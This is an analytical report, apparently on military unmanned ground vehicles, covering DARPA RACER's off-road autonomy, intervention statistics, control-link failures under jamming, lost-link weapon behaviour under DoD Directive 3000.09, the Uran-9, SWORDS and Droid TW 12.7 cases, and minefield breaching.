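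RACER's software can drive without satellite positioning or a route mapped in advance, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. Some other fast demonstrations do not test this ability. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a light military vehicle drove itself over rough ground at 5 m/s, but it used satellite positioning accurate to about 4 cm and a complete 3D model of the terrain, with no cameras or lidar. This is good evidence that the software can control the vehicle, but not that it can find a way across unfamiliar ground.

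Driving without an operator is harder at higher speeds. *RoadRunner M&M* (2024) reports that one RACER team's software took half a second to turn sensor readings into an estimate of where the vehicle could go. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a vehicle travels 6.7 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 2 m/s², a plausible figure for loose or wet ground, it needs another 45 metres to stop. The total, about 52 metres, is slightly farther than the map used by Triest and colleagues extends ahead of the vehicle. *AlphaTruck* (2026) reports a limit of about 10 m/s (36 km/h) for a one-fifth-scale truck, because faster driving blurs the sensor readings and leaves too little time to react.

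### Mud, vegetation, ditches and wire

Roads are hard, fairly flat and usually mapped in detail, and most things a car must avoid fall into a few familiar categories. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020) contrasts this with military off-road driving, which involves soft soils, hundreds of kinds of obstacle and no driving rules. Earlier military systems averaged no more than 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) in complex terrain.

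Software that judges terrain only by shape can confuse vegetation with solid obstacles, because tall grass and a boulder can have the same height. The software in *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) could not distinguish high grass from trees or rocks, so it took poor routes. Mistaking an obstacle for grass is more dangerous. In *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability*, Jia, Li and How (2025) simulated a rock hidden in tall grass. Software that relied on shape rated the rock and the grass as about equally difficult to cross and drove over the rock. Another program, which had learned from earlier drives, treated a tree as passable because its training included no collisions with anything similar.

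Mud is difficult because it looks much the same to a camera whether it is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. Software can estimate grip by comparing the speed it commanded with the speed the vehicle achieved, but only where the vehicle has already driven, so it may not detect deep mud until the vehicle is stuck.

Ditches and craters are hard to see from a distance. If a sensor is 2 metres above the ground and a ditch is 1 metre wide, then from 30 metres away the sensor can see only about 7 cm down the far wall, so it can't tell whether the ditch is shallow or very deep. From 5 metres away it can see 40 cm down, but by then a fast vehicle can't stop in time. False alarms also slow the vehicle, because it has to cross each supposed ditch at a safe speed. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) puts that speed at about 1–3 m/s, compared with 7–10 m/s for normal driving.

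**Wire** is thin enough for lidar pulses to miss, and it may look like a few stalks of grass. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, said in AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* that the software had no category for barbed-wire fences. He considered bombed-out vehicles fairly easy because the software can steer round them. Even the highest-resolution maps available to RACER lacked the necessary detail, and fighting would soon make them out of date.

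### What RACER achieved

DARPA wanted software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road at least as fast as a person could. Young's initial benchmark was the M1 Abrams tank, which he estimated averages about 28 km/h, depending on the terrain.

DARPA gave its teams identical vehicles so that it could compare their software. Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington took part in the first phase. Their two-ton wheeled vehicles, based on a Polaris buggy, carried several graphics processors and collected four terabytes of sensor data an hour, according to DARPA (2022). The second phase added a 12-ton tracked vehicle similar in size to planned robotic combat vehicles.

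The speeds and distances for three of the eight experiments come from DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022), DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) and DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024):

| Experiment | Terrain | Autonomous runs | Length of each run | Highest speed |
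|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, March–April 2022 | Californian desert | More than 40 | About 2 miles (3 km) | Just under 20 mph (32 km/h) |
| 3, March 2023 | Californian desert | More than 55 | 4–11 miles (6–18 km) | About 25 mph (40 km/h) |
| 4, late 2023 | Texan scrub, woods and creeks | More than 30 | 3–10 miles (5–16 km) | 30 mph (48 km/h) |

Experiment 2, in September 2022, added steeper hills and slippery slopes. Experiment 3 was the first with nobody aboard, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. The fleet covered 246 miles (396 km) in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph (16 km/h), well below both the top speed and Young's figure for the tank.

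The Texas experiment is the most impressive of the three. Neither team had worked in the area, received sensor data from it, or practiced before starting the official courses. The vehicles still drove more than 150 miles (241 km) and performed as well at night as during the day. The new tracked vehicle drove over 30 miles there, but in a simpler mode, following a set route.

Later results are reported in less detail. JPL (2024) announced "new speed and distance records" from Experiment 5 without giving the numbers. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that adapting the software to a new environment, which used to take weeks of retraining, now takes a day. This would help an army that moves from desert to forest or finds dry fields turning to mud, but a day is too long when the ground has changed within the past hour, such as when there is a new crater in the vehicle's path.

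In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the wheeled vehicles in a force-on-force exercise, a mock battle between two sides of real troops, at the National Training Center in California. The regiment played the enemy and sent the vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. One of its sergeants said the system was "working very well for what we need it to". Young said such vehicles could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory, but that distance describes the mission and was not measured in the exercise. DARPA did not publish how many vehicles took part, how far they drove or how often a person helped them.

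DARPA's announcements about Experiments 1, 3 and 4 also give no intervention rate, and neither does its closing article, which omits speeds and distances for the final tests as well. Someone must have counted interventions, because Young credited the teams in 2023 with reducing interaction with the vehicles during runs, and DARPA set stricter intervention goals for the second phase. The closing article says the vehicles showed in the final tests that they could navigate complex terrain "without human intervention", and it describes the November exercise under the heading "No Babysitter Needed". DARPA also uses the article to invite private equity firms to invest in the technology, so the missing numbers are a good reason for caution.

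### Cheap vehicles and expensive ones

People still drive most ordinary UGVs in Ukraine, and RAND noted that the vehicles' wheels and tracks can't follow infantry everywhere. In November 2026, Ukrainian soldiers had to rescue a UGV from sand near Kramatorsk. Better software might have kept it out of the sand but could not have freed it once the wheels had sunk. An AI-driven supply vehicle covered 19 km near Kharkiv, which shows that longer autonomous trips are possible in the war, although a single success doesn't show how reliable they are.

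Cost and size explain some of the difference between RACER and Ukraine's vehicles. The JPL software described in *RoadRunner M&M* ran on a powerful desktop processor and four graphics cards, which are easier to justify on a 12-ton combat vehicle than on a cheap supply cart. RAND counts small size and a low profile as advantages because they make a UGV harder to detect, but a small vehicle can get stuck in a ditch that a large tracked one would cross.

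Autonomous driving is possible with cheap hardware. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert et al., 2026) describes a small robot that drove through forest and over gravel using one ordinary camera and no graphics processor. Four versions of the software covered 4.47 km in total, and the best drove 99% of its route by itself. But the trials took 119 minutes, an average of about 2.3 km/h. At that pace a 15 km trip would take more than six hours, and RAND notes that the enemy can see and hit almost anything moving within 20 km of the front line.

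**Software technique** accounts for other differences, and Triest and colleagues give the clearest evidence. They ran the same full-size all-terrain vehicle round a snowy 1.4 km course with four versions of its software, at average speeds of 4.3 to 5.2 m/s. The weakest version needed four interventions, and the two best needed one each. One version planned a path straight through a group of traffic cones, which it had not encountered in training. A version that gave more weight to the worst plausible outcome went round them, but its average speed was slightly lower.

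Better autonomous-driving software will reach cheap vehicles because it costs little to copy, but speed and ground clearance will probably still cost money. In *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, Luber and Navas (2025) want the Pentagon to stop buying ground vehicles that lack autonomous capabilities, but even they accept that driving off-road is still harder than driving on roads.

The Pentagon planned another trial, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October 2026 in North Dakota. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* reports that the Pentagon wanted vehicles that avoid obstacles by themselves, and that troops would operate them in realistic conditions and comment on their usability. Such comments are useful to a buyer, but they can't replace a count of how often operators had to intervene.

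### The odds of finishing a mission unaided

Suppose interventions fall at random along the route, with an average of *d* kilometres between them. The chance of driving *L* kilometres without one is

$$P = e^{-L/d}$$

Even a vehicle that averages 15 km between interventions will usually need help on a 15 km mission, because the distance between interventions varies and is usually shorter than the average.

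| Average distance between interventions | One vehicle, 15 km | One vehicle, 15 km out and back | Four vehicles, 15 km each, none needing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 50 km | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 150 km | 90% | 82% | 67% |

The last column matters most for staffing. With 150 km between interventions, a supervisor of four vehicles has a one-in-three chance of having to help at least one, which is manageable for one person. At 15 km, the supervisor will almost certainly have to help at least one, and possibly two at once.

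DARPA reported successful RACER runs in Texas but not the number of interventions, so RACER could fall almost anywhere in this table. If the vehicles needed 10 interventions in their 241 km, they averaged 24 km between interventions and had about a 54% chance of completing a 15 km mission unaided. With 50 interventions, the chance was about 4%. If they needed none, the average was probably at least 80 km (with 95% confidence), which makes the chance at least 83%.

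At the best rate Triest and colleagues measured, one intervention in 1.4 km, an unaided 15 km trip would be practically impossible. This rate is not a fair forecast for most routes, because they designed the course to force the vehicle to deal with vegetation and man-made obstacles, and one short run per version is too little to estimate an average reliably. Still, it shows how far measured performance can fall short of what a reconnaissance mission needs.

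Studies also define interventions differently. Triest and colleagues told their safety operator to step in only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress. Bonilla and colleagues counted every time the operator switched off autonomous mode, including for brief corrections at sharp turns. Percentages are even harder to interpret because they don't show how often a person took over. If a vehicle drives 99% of a 15 km route by itself, a person drives the other 150 metres, which could involve one intervention or thirty.

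### What an enemy does to the odds

The formula holds only if each kilometre is about equally dangerous and failures are independent of each other, and neither is true when an enemy is trying to stop the vehicles.

An enemy who watches a few vehicles pass will learn which route they tend to take and where they slow down. If the vehicles' software avoids tall grass, the enemy can put wire across the open track. Suppose vehicles that averaged 150 km between interventions in trials have a 90% chance of getting through, and the enemy then blocks the only ford with something the software cannot recognise. That chance falls to almost zero for every vehicle with the same software, so sending four doesn't help much. A human driver who was fooled could warn the others, and software could share a warning too, but first somebody or something has to work out what went wrong.

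Stopping is also more dangerous on a battlefield. On a test course, a vehicle that halts in front of a bush loses a few minutes while the operator steers it round, but within range of enemy drones it may be hit in that time. An army therefore needs to know how quickly an operator can help as well as how often the vehicle needs help. If the enemy is jamming the link, the operator may not be able to help at all.

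Young said in 2023 that avoiding the enemy was a "next-level skill", because a vehicle must first be able to cope with the terrain, and that it would typically need different sensors and algorithms. He still planned for RACER's second phase to include some tactics, such as not driving along a hill crest where the vehicle would stand out against the sky. The 2025 exercise was more relevant than a desert course because it put the vehicles among troops who were trying to beat them, but its results have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell how well the vehicles coped.

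### What better driving leaves for people to do

Better driving software should steadily take over steering, choosing a path between obstacles and backing out of dead ends, which make up most of the minute-by-minute work of remote operation. The supervisor can then respond to alerts instead of watching constantly. *AnyTraverse* (2025) tested a system that alerts its operator to unfamiliar obstacles. The alerts became less frequent as the system operated in an environment, then levelled off at occasional alerts about new obstacles. Battlefields keep producing new obstacles, so the alerts will probably continue there for longer than on a farm or in a quarry.

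Someone still has to choose where the vehicle goes and decide whether the trip is worth the risk. For example, if a bridge is down and the only drivable detour passes a village full of civilians, a person has to decide whether to take it. However well the software drives, people also have to pull vehicles out of the mud, repair them and, if they are armed, decide what they may attack. In 2002 the National Research Council expected that UGVs would not approach a ratio of one soldier per vehicle until 2025 or later, partly because robots needed so many technicians.

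Armies could settle much of the remaining argument about driving with a fairly modest trial. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has at least a 90% chance of finishing a 15 km mission unaided, testers would need about 430 km of driving without an intervention. That is a little more than RACER's fleet drove in March 2023. Showing at least a 99% chance would take about 4,500 km. The vehicles would have to drive on ground their developers had never seen, in wet and dry weather, while a separate team dug ditches, strung wire and tried to predict their routes. The published results should include the average speed, the cause and length of every intervention, and how many people the vehicles needed in total.

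## What happens when the link is lost or the vehicle fails

Good driving software can carry a vehicle through a gap in radio coverage. But if a person has to approve every shot, the gun needs a working link, and the link is often the weakest part of a UGV. Other parts fail too, and the remedies differ:

| What fails | Example | What an operator can do remotely | What someone may have to do at the vehicle |
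|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Jamming or a hill blocks the signal | Change channel or send up a relay drone | Recover the vehicle |
| Position | Jammed satellite navigation puts the vehicle 200 metres off on the map | Steer by landmarks | Usually nothing |
| Sensing | Mud covers the main camera | Use another camera or a drone's view | Clean or replace the camera |
| Mobility | Wire tangles in a track | Rock the vehicle back and forth | Cut it free or tow it |
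| Weapon | A round jams, or the turret turns without a command | Cut power to the turret | Clear and unload the gun |
| Software | The program freezes, or marks a friendly soldier as a target | Restart it or take manual control | Install a corrected version |
| Capture or hacking | The enemy takes the vehicle or sends it false commands | Lock the gun and erase the radio keys | Recover or destroy the vehicle |

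When the link is lost, the vehicle and its operator can no longer exchange signals. This makes almost every other fault harder to deal with, because most remote remedies depend on the link. For example, an operator with a drone overhead can steer a vehicle that can no longer determine its position, but only if the steering commands reach it.

When remote fixes fail, a person may have to go into a dangerous area. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, former US Marine bomb-disposal technician Jorge Rivero recalls that his team's robot regularly lost contact around buildings and ditches in Afghanistan in 2013. This was the team's most common cause of mission failure, and the team leader then had to approach the bomb and disarm it by hand. Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade can sometimes send another robot instead. *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, an article from the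 Washington think tank CEPA, describes how a UGV nicknamed "Mr. Hook" recovered a broken-down vehicle weighing nearly 270 kg with its load. People still planned the recovery and drove Mr. Hook, but from a safer distance.

### How links fail

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the vehicle's receiver uses. Radio signals weaken at least with the square of distance, so if the operator is 8 km behind the vehicle and a jammer of the same power is 2 km in front of it, the noise reaches the vehicle at least 16 times as strongly as the commands do. The operator's own receiver is 10 km from the jammer, so video may keep arriving after the commands stop getting through. The operator could then see civilians enter the line of fire but be unable to stop the gun.

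Rivero reports that Ukrainian operators contend with both Russian jamming and "electronic fratricide", which is interference from their own side.

Even on perfectly flat ground, the curve of the earth limits how far apart two antennas can be and still reach each other, to roughly

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance in kilometres and the heights *h* are in metres. For antennas 1 metre and 2 metres above the ground, that is about 10 km. If an aircraft lifts one of them to 100 metres, it is about 45 km. Real ground has woods and villages on it, so practical ranges are shorter. Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, told CEPA that his unit's signal typically reaches about 7 km, or 30 km with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter.

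Satellite links work beyond the horizon, but trees can block them. A Latvian soldier quoted in Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity* says dense forest can quickly degrade the Starlink connection of a Latvian-made UGV. Eugene adds that a Starlink terminal needs GPS to locate itself, so heavy jamming can cut off both the vehicle's positioning and its control link. He once helped guide a UGV carrying a casualty across 1.7 km of dangerous ground while the connection dropped every five metres. The trip took two and a half hours, and he estimates that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

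A supplier can also end the service. After Russian forces lost access to Starlink, they reportedly had to control their ground robots directly with handheld consoles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*. Controlling the robots this way again exposes operators to the danger the robots were supposed to keep them out of.

Delay is more dangerous at higher speeds. At 20 km/h a vehicle covers 2.8 metres in half a second, so an operator whose video is half a second late may see a ditch just ahead when the front wheels are already in it. Poor video quality makes this worse. *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* attributes the poor quality to limited bandwidth, since a Starlink terminal on a UGV may provide as little as 10 megabits per second.

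Delay matters more when firing a gun than when steering. In *Army Studies Challenges of Remote Lethality*, Robert Testa, who led work on remote weapons at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army research site, gave a target of at most 250 milliseconds of video delay, which he said is about the point at which people start to notice it. He said aerial drones can tolerate slower satellite links because they launch one guided missile, whereas an armed UGV fires unguided bullets at ten per second. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command to stop takes as long to return, the gun fires five more rounds after a civilian steps into view. If the operator also needs half a second to react, it fires another five.

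### Relays, fibre and spare links

Small Wars Journal reports that most Ukrainian units are trying to move from analogue radios, which are easy to jam, to networks that combine several relays with satellite links. These networks are much more resilient, but they add to costs that already discourage units from adopting ground robots. One of the 92nd Brigade's UGVs has 16 connection points and automatically switches to the best link.

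Spare links help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three links is down 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three are down only 0.1% of the time. But one jammer may affect two of them, and a single forest may block all three. In a chain of relays, every relay has to work. A signal that passes through four relays, each working 95% of the time, gets through about 81% of the time.

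Brave1 tested fibre-optic cable on seven UGV models in spring 2025. The vehicles withstood jamming but stalled when their cables caught on debris and vegetation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's clever fiber optic robots outwit Russian jammers* (2025). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive quoted by Small Wars Journal, still thinks fibre may be the more effective solution to the immediate problem.

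Fibre-optic cable suits a gun that drives a short way and then stays in place on guard much better than it suits a supply vehicle. The supply vehicle lays cable across kilometres of debris on every trip, so it has more chances to snag it. RAND points out that shrapnel can still cut the cable. But where an army can run a cable to a guard gun, it can't easily use jamming as a reason to let the gun choose its own targets.

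### What the vehicle does without its operator

Designers have to decide in advance what a vehicle will do when its link fails. Many current vehicles seem to handle link loss badly. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware* that a robot that loses its control channel either stops or goes out of control.

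In one safer design, the operator's console sends a short signal several times a second, and the gun stops firing if no signal arrives for, say, 0.3 seconds. A gun that fires ten rounds a second would then fire about three more rounds after the last signal. A longer limit would cause fewer needless stoppages on a weak link but would let the gun fire more rounds unsupervised.

The vehicle also needs instructions for the minutes and hours after that:

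| Lost-link behaviour | Danger to friendly troops | Danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stop moving | The vehicle blocks the only road, or the enemy takes a loaded gun | Residents approach a vehicle that looks abandoned |
| Hold fire | Troops who rely on the gun lose its cover, perhaps without knowing it | Little from the gun itself |
| Return | Sentries take it for an enemy vehicle, or an enemy drone follows it to the crew's shelter | It may hit people who have come onto the road since it passed |
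| Continue the mission | It drives or fires into an area that its own side has since entered | It acts on old information, and nobody can call it off |
| Disable itself | An explosive charge may injure soldiers who come to recover it | A charge that fails to go off leaves a bomb behind |

A designer can combine these responses, and it makes sense to start with the mildest and move to the others only as the break goes on. Holding fire immediately does little harm if the break lasts two seconds, because the gun can resume firing as soon as the operator is back. Driving home after two seconds would be wasteful, and setting off a self-destruct charge can't be undone. Locking the gun and erasing the radio keys disables the vehicle less drastically than blowing it up.

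Nearby troops need to know what the vehicle will do. If the gun covering a trench falls silent, the soldiers in the trench have to find out before the enemy does, perhaps through a separate radio alarm. If the vehicle returns by itself, the sentries on its route need to expect it. (A vehicle that stops halfway through a minefield creates a separate problem, because it can block the lane for everyone behind.)

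### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 aims to keep failures from causing "unintended engagements". The Department of Defense defines these as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Several of its requirements bear on a lost link:

- **Limits on the engagement.** The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A gun with no link can't get that input, so it would have to break off.
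- **Clear displays and controls.** Operators must be able to see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. On a remotely operated gun, this should include a warning when the video has frozen.
- **Protection against interference.** Designers must guard the hardware and software against tampering and cyberattack.
- **Realistic testing.** Testers must try the system against an opponent who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After later changes, they must check that the critical safety features still work.

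The testing rules also cover what the directive calls operating states. A gun changes state when it switches from remote control to holding fire, and a software update could alter when that switch happens. The Pentagon's testing office can order further tests of each new or revised state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the officials reviewing it must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

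The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest possible level, while the weapon still does its job. It rules out making a weapon safe by having it never engage targets. It gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves Pentagon officials to set the thresholds.

The 2023 version also does not prescribe one lost-link behaviour for every weapon. The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select and engage new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that sentence, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, since such a weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. An approved autonomous weapon may continue operating within its limits after the link is lost.

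Supervised weapons are harder to classify. If a UGV's anti-drone gun kept firing after the link failed, nobody could stop it, so it would probably lose its exemption from senior review.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a remotely operated combat vehicle the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. It was designed to be controlled from up to 3 km away, but in trials in Syria the usable distance among low-rise buildings was only 300 to 500 metres, as Bendett reported in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (2018). Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

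Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports that the suspension and track rollers were also unreliable, and that the cannon had six delays and one complete failure. The vehicle could fire only when stationary because its weapons and sights were not stabilised.

The findings came from A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, who presented them at a conference in April 2018. An official criticising his own country's weapon is more believable than a rival, but Bendett still added "if true". Task & Purpose noted that it was unclear what "loss of control" meant. The operator may have lost the video, the steering or everything, and the vehicle may have stopped or kept going. The reports also don't give the hours of operation, and nineteen losses of control would be terrible in 20 hours but tolerable for many jobs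 in 2,000.

The difference between short and long breaks matters for design. A vehicle programmed to hold fire, wait five minutes and then drive back would have stayed in place during all 17 short breaks. It would probably have started back during the long ones, if it could find the way.

Anisimov concluded that unmanned ground systems would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. He recommended using them against fixed targets, preferably from a standstill, with repair crews close by and other troops alongside. But in January 2019 the head of Kalashnikov, the manufacturer, said that the Russian military had accepted the Uran-9 and that the first production batch was nearly complete (Military Periscope, 2019). This shows that an army may field a vehicle soon after a bad trial, though not that engineers had fixed the faults.

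### SWORDS in Iraq

The US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007. Each carried a light machine gun that a soldier controlled remotely. The following year a story spread that the robots had threatened American soldiers, and The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described one apparently trying to aim at them.

In the better-supported account, the robot's turret moved without a command, but no gun fired by itself. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reports that Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, described the movement at a conference and said "everybody lost confidence in it". The Army kept the robots in fixed positions behind sandbags instead of sending them on patrol. Robert Quinn of the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, complained that a mobile weapon that couldn't move might as well be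 on a tripod.

Foster-Miller disputed part of this account. Its spokesperson, Cynthia Black, called the story of the moving gun an "urban legend" in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). She acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. One came from a loose wire and another from a broken solder joint. In the third, the robot spent two and a half hours on a 45-degree slope until its motor overheated and shut off, and it slid down. Black had an interest in reassuring customers, and she didn't make clear whether the gun turned in any of these cases. Fahey told Danger Room that the robots were still deployed, which is consistent with their sitting unused behind sandbags.

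An operator watching a screen can't prevent a loose wire from turning a turret, and may not be able to stop it if the fault is in the control circuit. So engineers doubled the wiring and the solder, and Army leaders restricted what the robots could do. Troops can also stay out of the gun's arc of fire.

Fahey blamed haste, since the Army had developed SWORDS in response to an urgent request, without thorough engineering. The Pentagon can still move quickly, because the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. That waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules. Fahey also warned that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years, which gives their supporters a reason to want careful oversight.

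### Forty-five days on the front line

In 2025 a Ukrainian Droid TW 12.7 reportedly held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, says the Droid's fire suppressed every Russian attempt to break through and that the unit lost nobody. If this is right, Anisimov's forecast was too pessimistic. But the Ukrainians used the Droid much as he had recommended, in a defensive position with repair crews nearby.

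The vehicle had a lot of help from people and aerial drones. Its operator sat about 10 km away, and the drones watched the area continuously and reported enemy movement, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). A command and observation post requested its missions. Every two days it drove back to a crew sheltering about 4 km from the line of contact, who serviced and reloaded the gun and charged the batteries, as the unit's commander explained in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought extra batteries.

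A vehicle serviced every two days makes about 22 round trips in 45 days. The Droid's top speed is 7 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground robot takes over trench duty, holds line for 45 days*, so a round trip of 4 km each way takes more than an hour. Including servicing, the Droid was away for roughly 6% to 10% of the time. The published accounts contain no information on what covered the position during those hours.

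Ammunition was also limited. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, the gun holds 300 rounds. At ten rounds a second, that is about half a minute of continuous fire. The robot must have fired sparingly, faced small attacks, or been reloaded more often than the commander described.

The Droid clearly reduced the number of people in danger, but may not have reduced the total number needed. Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks* relays the commander's statement to The Telegraph that the robot replaced three to six soldiers. Nobody has published the number of operators, drone pilots and mechanics behind it. Rivero puts a typical workshop in a Ukrainian brigade's unmanned systems battalion at 10 to 12 people, though it looks after many machines.

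The accounts also disagree with each other:

- **When it happened.** Washington Technology's article dates the mission to the summer and Business Insider's to December. But the commander's claim was already in the press on 20 November, and the company he leads dates only from September. Autumn fits best.
- **Where it happened.** The corps described one key intersection, while the commander told Business Insider that the robot worked from several positions.
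- **How hard the fighting was.** The intersection was supposedly under constant attack, yet the robot was never hit and the Russians reportedly never realised that they were facing a machine.
- **How well the drones could see.** The corps spoke of continuous surveillance from the air. Nasha Niva's version has the robot proving especially useful in fog, rain and snow, when drones couldn't see.

All of this comes from the unit, its parent formations or the manufacturer. The published video shows the Droid moving through a tree line and firing, which is good evidence that it fought but doesn't show for how long. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Atlantic Council, 2026) accepts the mission as a sign of what UGVs can do, but notes that soldiers still have to clear and hold ground when Russian troops enter a town.

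None of the accounts reports how often the link failed or what the gun did when that happened. These are the most important missing facts for the argument about oversight.

### Whether the gun should fall silent or act alone

Human approval depends on a link that the enemy has reason to cut. One answer is that the gun must not fire when the link is lost. Ukrainian officials insist that a soldier stays part of the decision. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska explained to Washington Technology that children and elderly people still live in areas where Ukrainian forces operate, so letting a robot decide to kill there would be very dangerous. Testa took a similar view of American weapons. He said that his branch could easily make a gun that aims and fires by itself, but that the sensors and processors of the time gave little or no assurance about what it would hit.

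The other answer to a lost link is that the gun must keep operating by itself, so that jamming can't stop it. If the gun instead holds its fire, the number of attacks it fails to respond to depends on why the link fails. Suppose hills and weather cut the link 5% of the time. If attacks come at random, the gun fails to respond to about 5% of them. But an enemy who can jam the link will do it just before attacking, and the gun could then fail to respond to nearly every attack. Trials without a determined jammer will therefore make holding fire look much better than it is.

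If the gun instead switches to automatic fire when jammed, the enemy can choose when to remove human judgement. He could jam it while refugees are on the road, so that it kills them and discredits the army that owns it, or he could learn what its software fails to recognise. If the software starts attacking the wrong people, the operator has no way to stop it. A fault like the one in SWORDS would be far more dangerous in a gun that could also fire on its own.

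The consequences of a gun falling silent also depend on whether soldiers rely on it for protection. If it guards an empty crossroads, the army may lose some ground and a vehicle worth under $30,000, but no crew. If eight soldiers in a trench depend on it, they may die, so their commander will want the gun to keep firing when the link is lost. Relying on a single radio-controlled gun is often a poor choice, because the commander can reduce this pressure by giving the soldiers mortars that cover the same ground or a second gun controlled by cable.

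As a compromise, the gun could still shoot at incoming drones but not at people when the link is down, provided that its sensors reliably tell the two apart and that falling bullets don't endanger anyone beyond. This would protect the vehicle from drones without automating the decision about whether a particular person may be attacked. However, the gun would not stop infantry who jam the link and then walk past the vehicle.

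For now, the better rule seems to be that an armed UGV that has lost its link should not fire at people wherever civilians might be present, because there is little evidence that software can recognise people the law protects. This rule is harder to defend where civilians are certainly absent and soldiers have no other cover. Ukrainian units could narrow the disagreement by recording how many hours their armed UGVs were out of contact, how many attacks came during those hours, and what happened to the positions the vehicles were guarding.

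## Breaching, mine clearing and other engineering work

Much of the argument about armed UGVs doesn't apply to a mine-clearing vehicle, because it has no gun that must stop firing if the control link is lost. Its mistakes can still kill people, though usually on its own side. If it leaves one live mine in a lane, the crew of the next tank may drive over it.

The U.S. Army's *Combined-Arms Breaching Operations* (2000) describes breaching as "perhaps the single, most difficult combat task a force can encounter". The manual tells commanders to plan on losing half of their mobility equipment, such as mine ploughs and explosive charges. The Army has since replaced the manual but still teaches its five steps for breaching.

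### A breach step by step

Suppose an army has to get its tanks through a minefield 100 metres deep, with enemy soldiers in trenches behind it.

1. **Suppress.** Tanks and artillery fire at the defenders so that they can't shoot at the engineers.
2. **Obscure.** Smoke hides the engineers from the defenders.
3. **Secure.** Troops keep the enemy away from the place where the lane will go, on both sides of the minefield.
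4. **Reduce.** A vehicle fires a rocket that pulls a line charge, a long string of explosives, across the minefield. The blast destroys many of the mines. A vehicle with a plough or roller then drives through to deal with the rest, which engineers call proofing, and the engineers mark the lane.
5. **Assault.** Other troops drive through the lane and attack the defenders.

In the manual's sample timetable, the assault ends 45 minutes after the first contact with the minefield. Making two lanes takes seven of those minutes. Six people control parts of the operation, including the artillery, the smoke and the assault troops. A vehicle that made lanes by itself would spare engineers some very dangerous minutes, but it would leave most of the other decisions to the same people.

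| Decision | What software could do | What a person would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the lane | Map the mines, slopes and soft ground from drone images | Whether the enemy left a gap as a trap, and where the attack needs to come out |
| Sending in the vehicles | Count the enemy guns still firing and measure the smoke | Whether a silent enemy gun is destroyed or waiting |
| Timing the charge | Check that the charge points the right way, and fire it on command | Whether friendly troops are clear and the assault troops are ready |
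| Declaring the lane safe | Record where the plough went and estimate how many mines remain | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Changing the plan | Suggest another lane | Whether the rest of the attack can wait for it |

The manual calls sending in the breach force a "critical decision point" and suggests criteria for it, such as the number of enemy vehicles destroyed and the number of mine-clearing vehicles left. Software could check those two, but confirming that the support force has suppressed the enemy would be harder.

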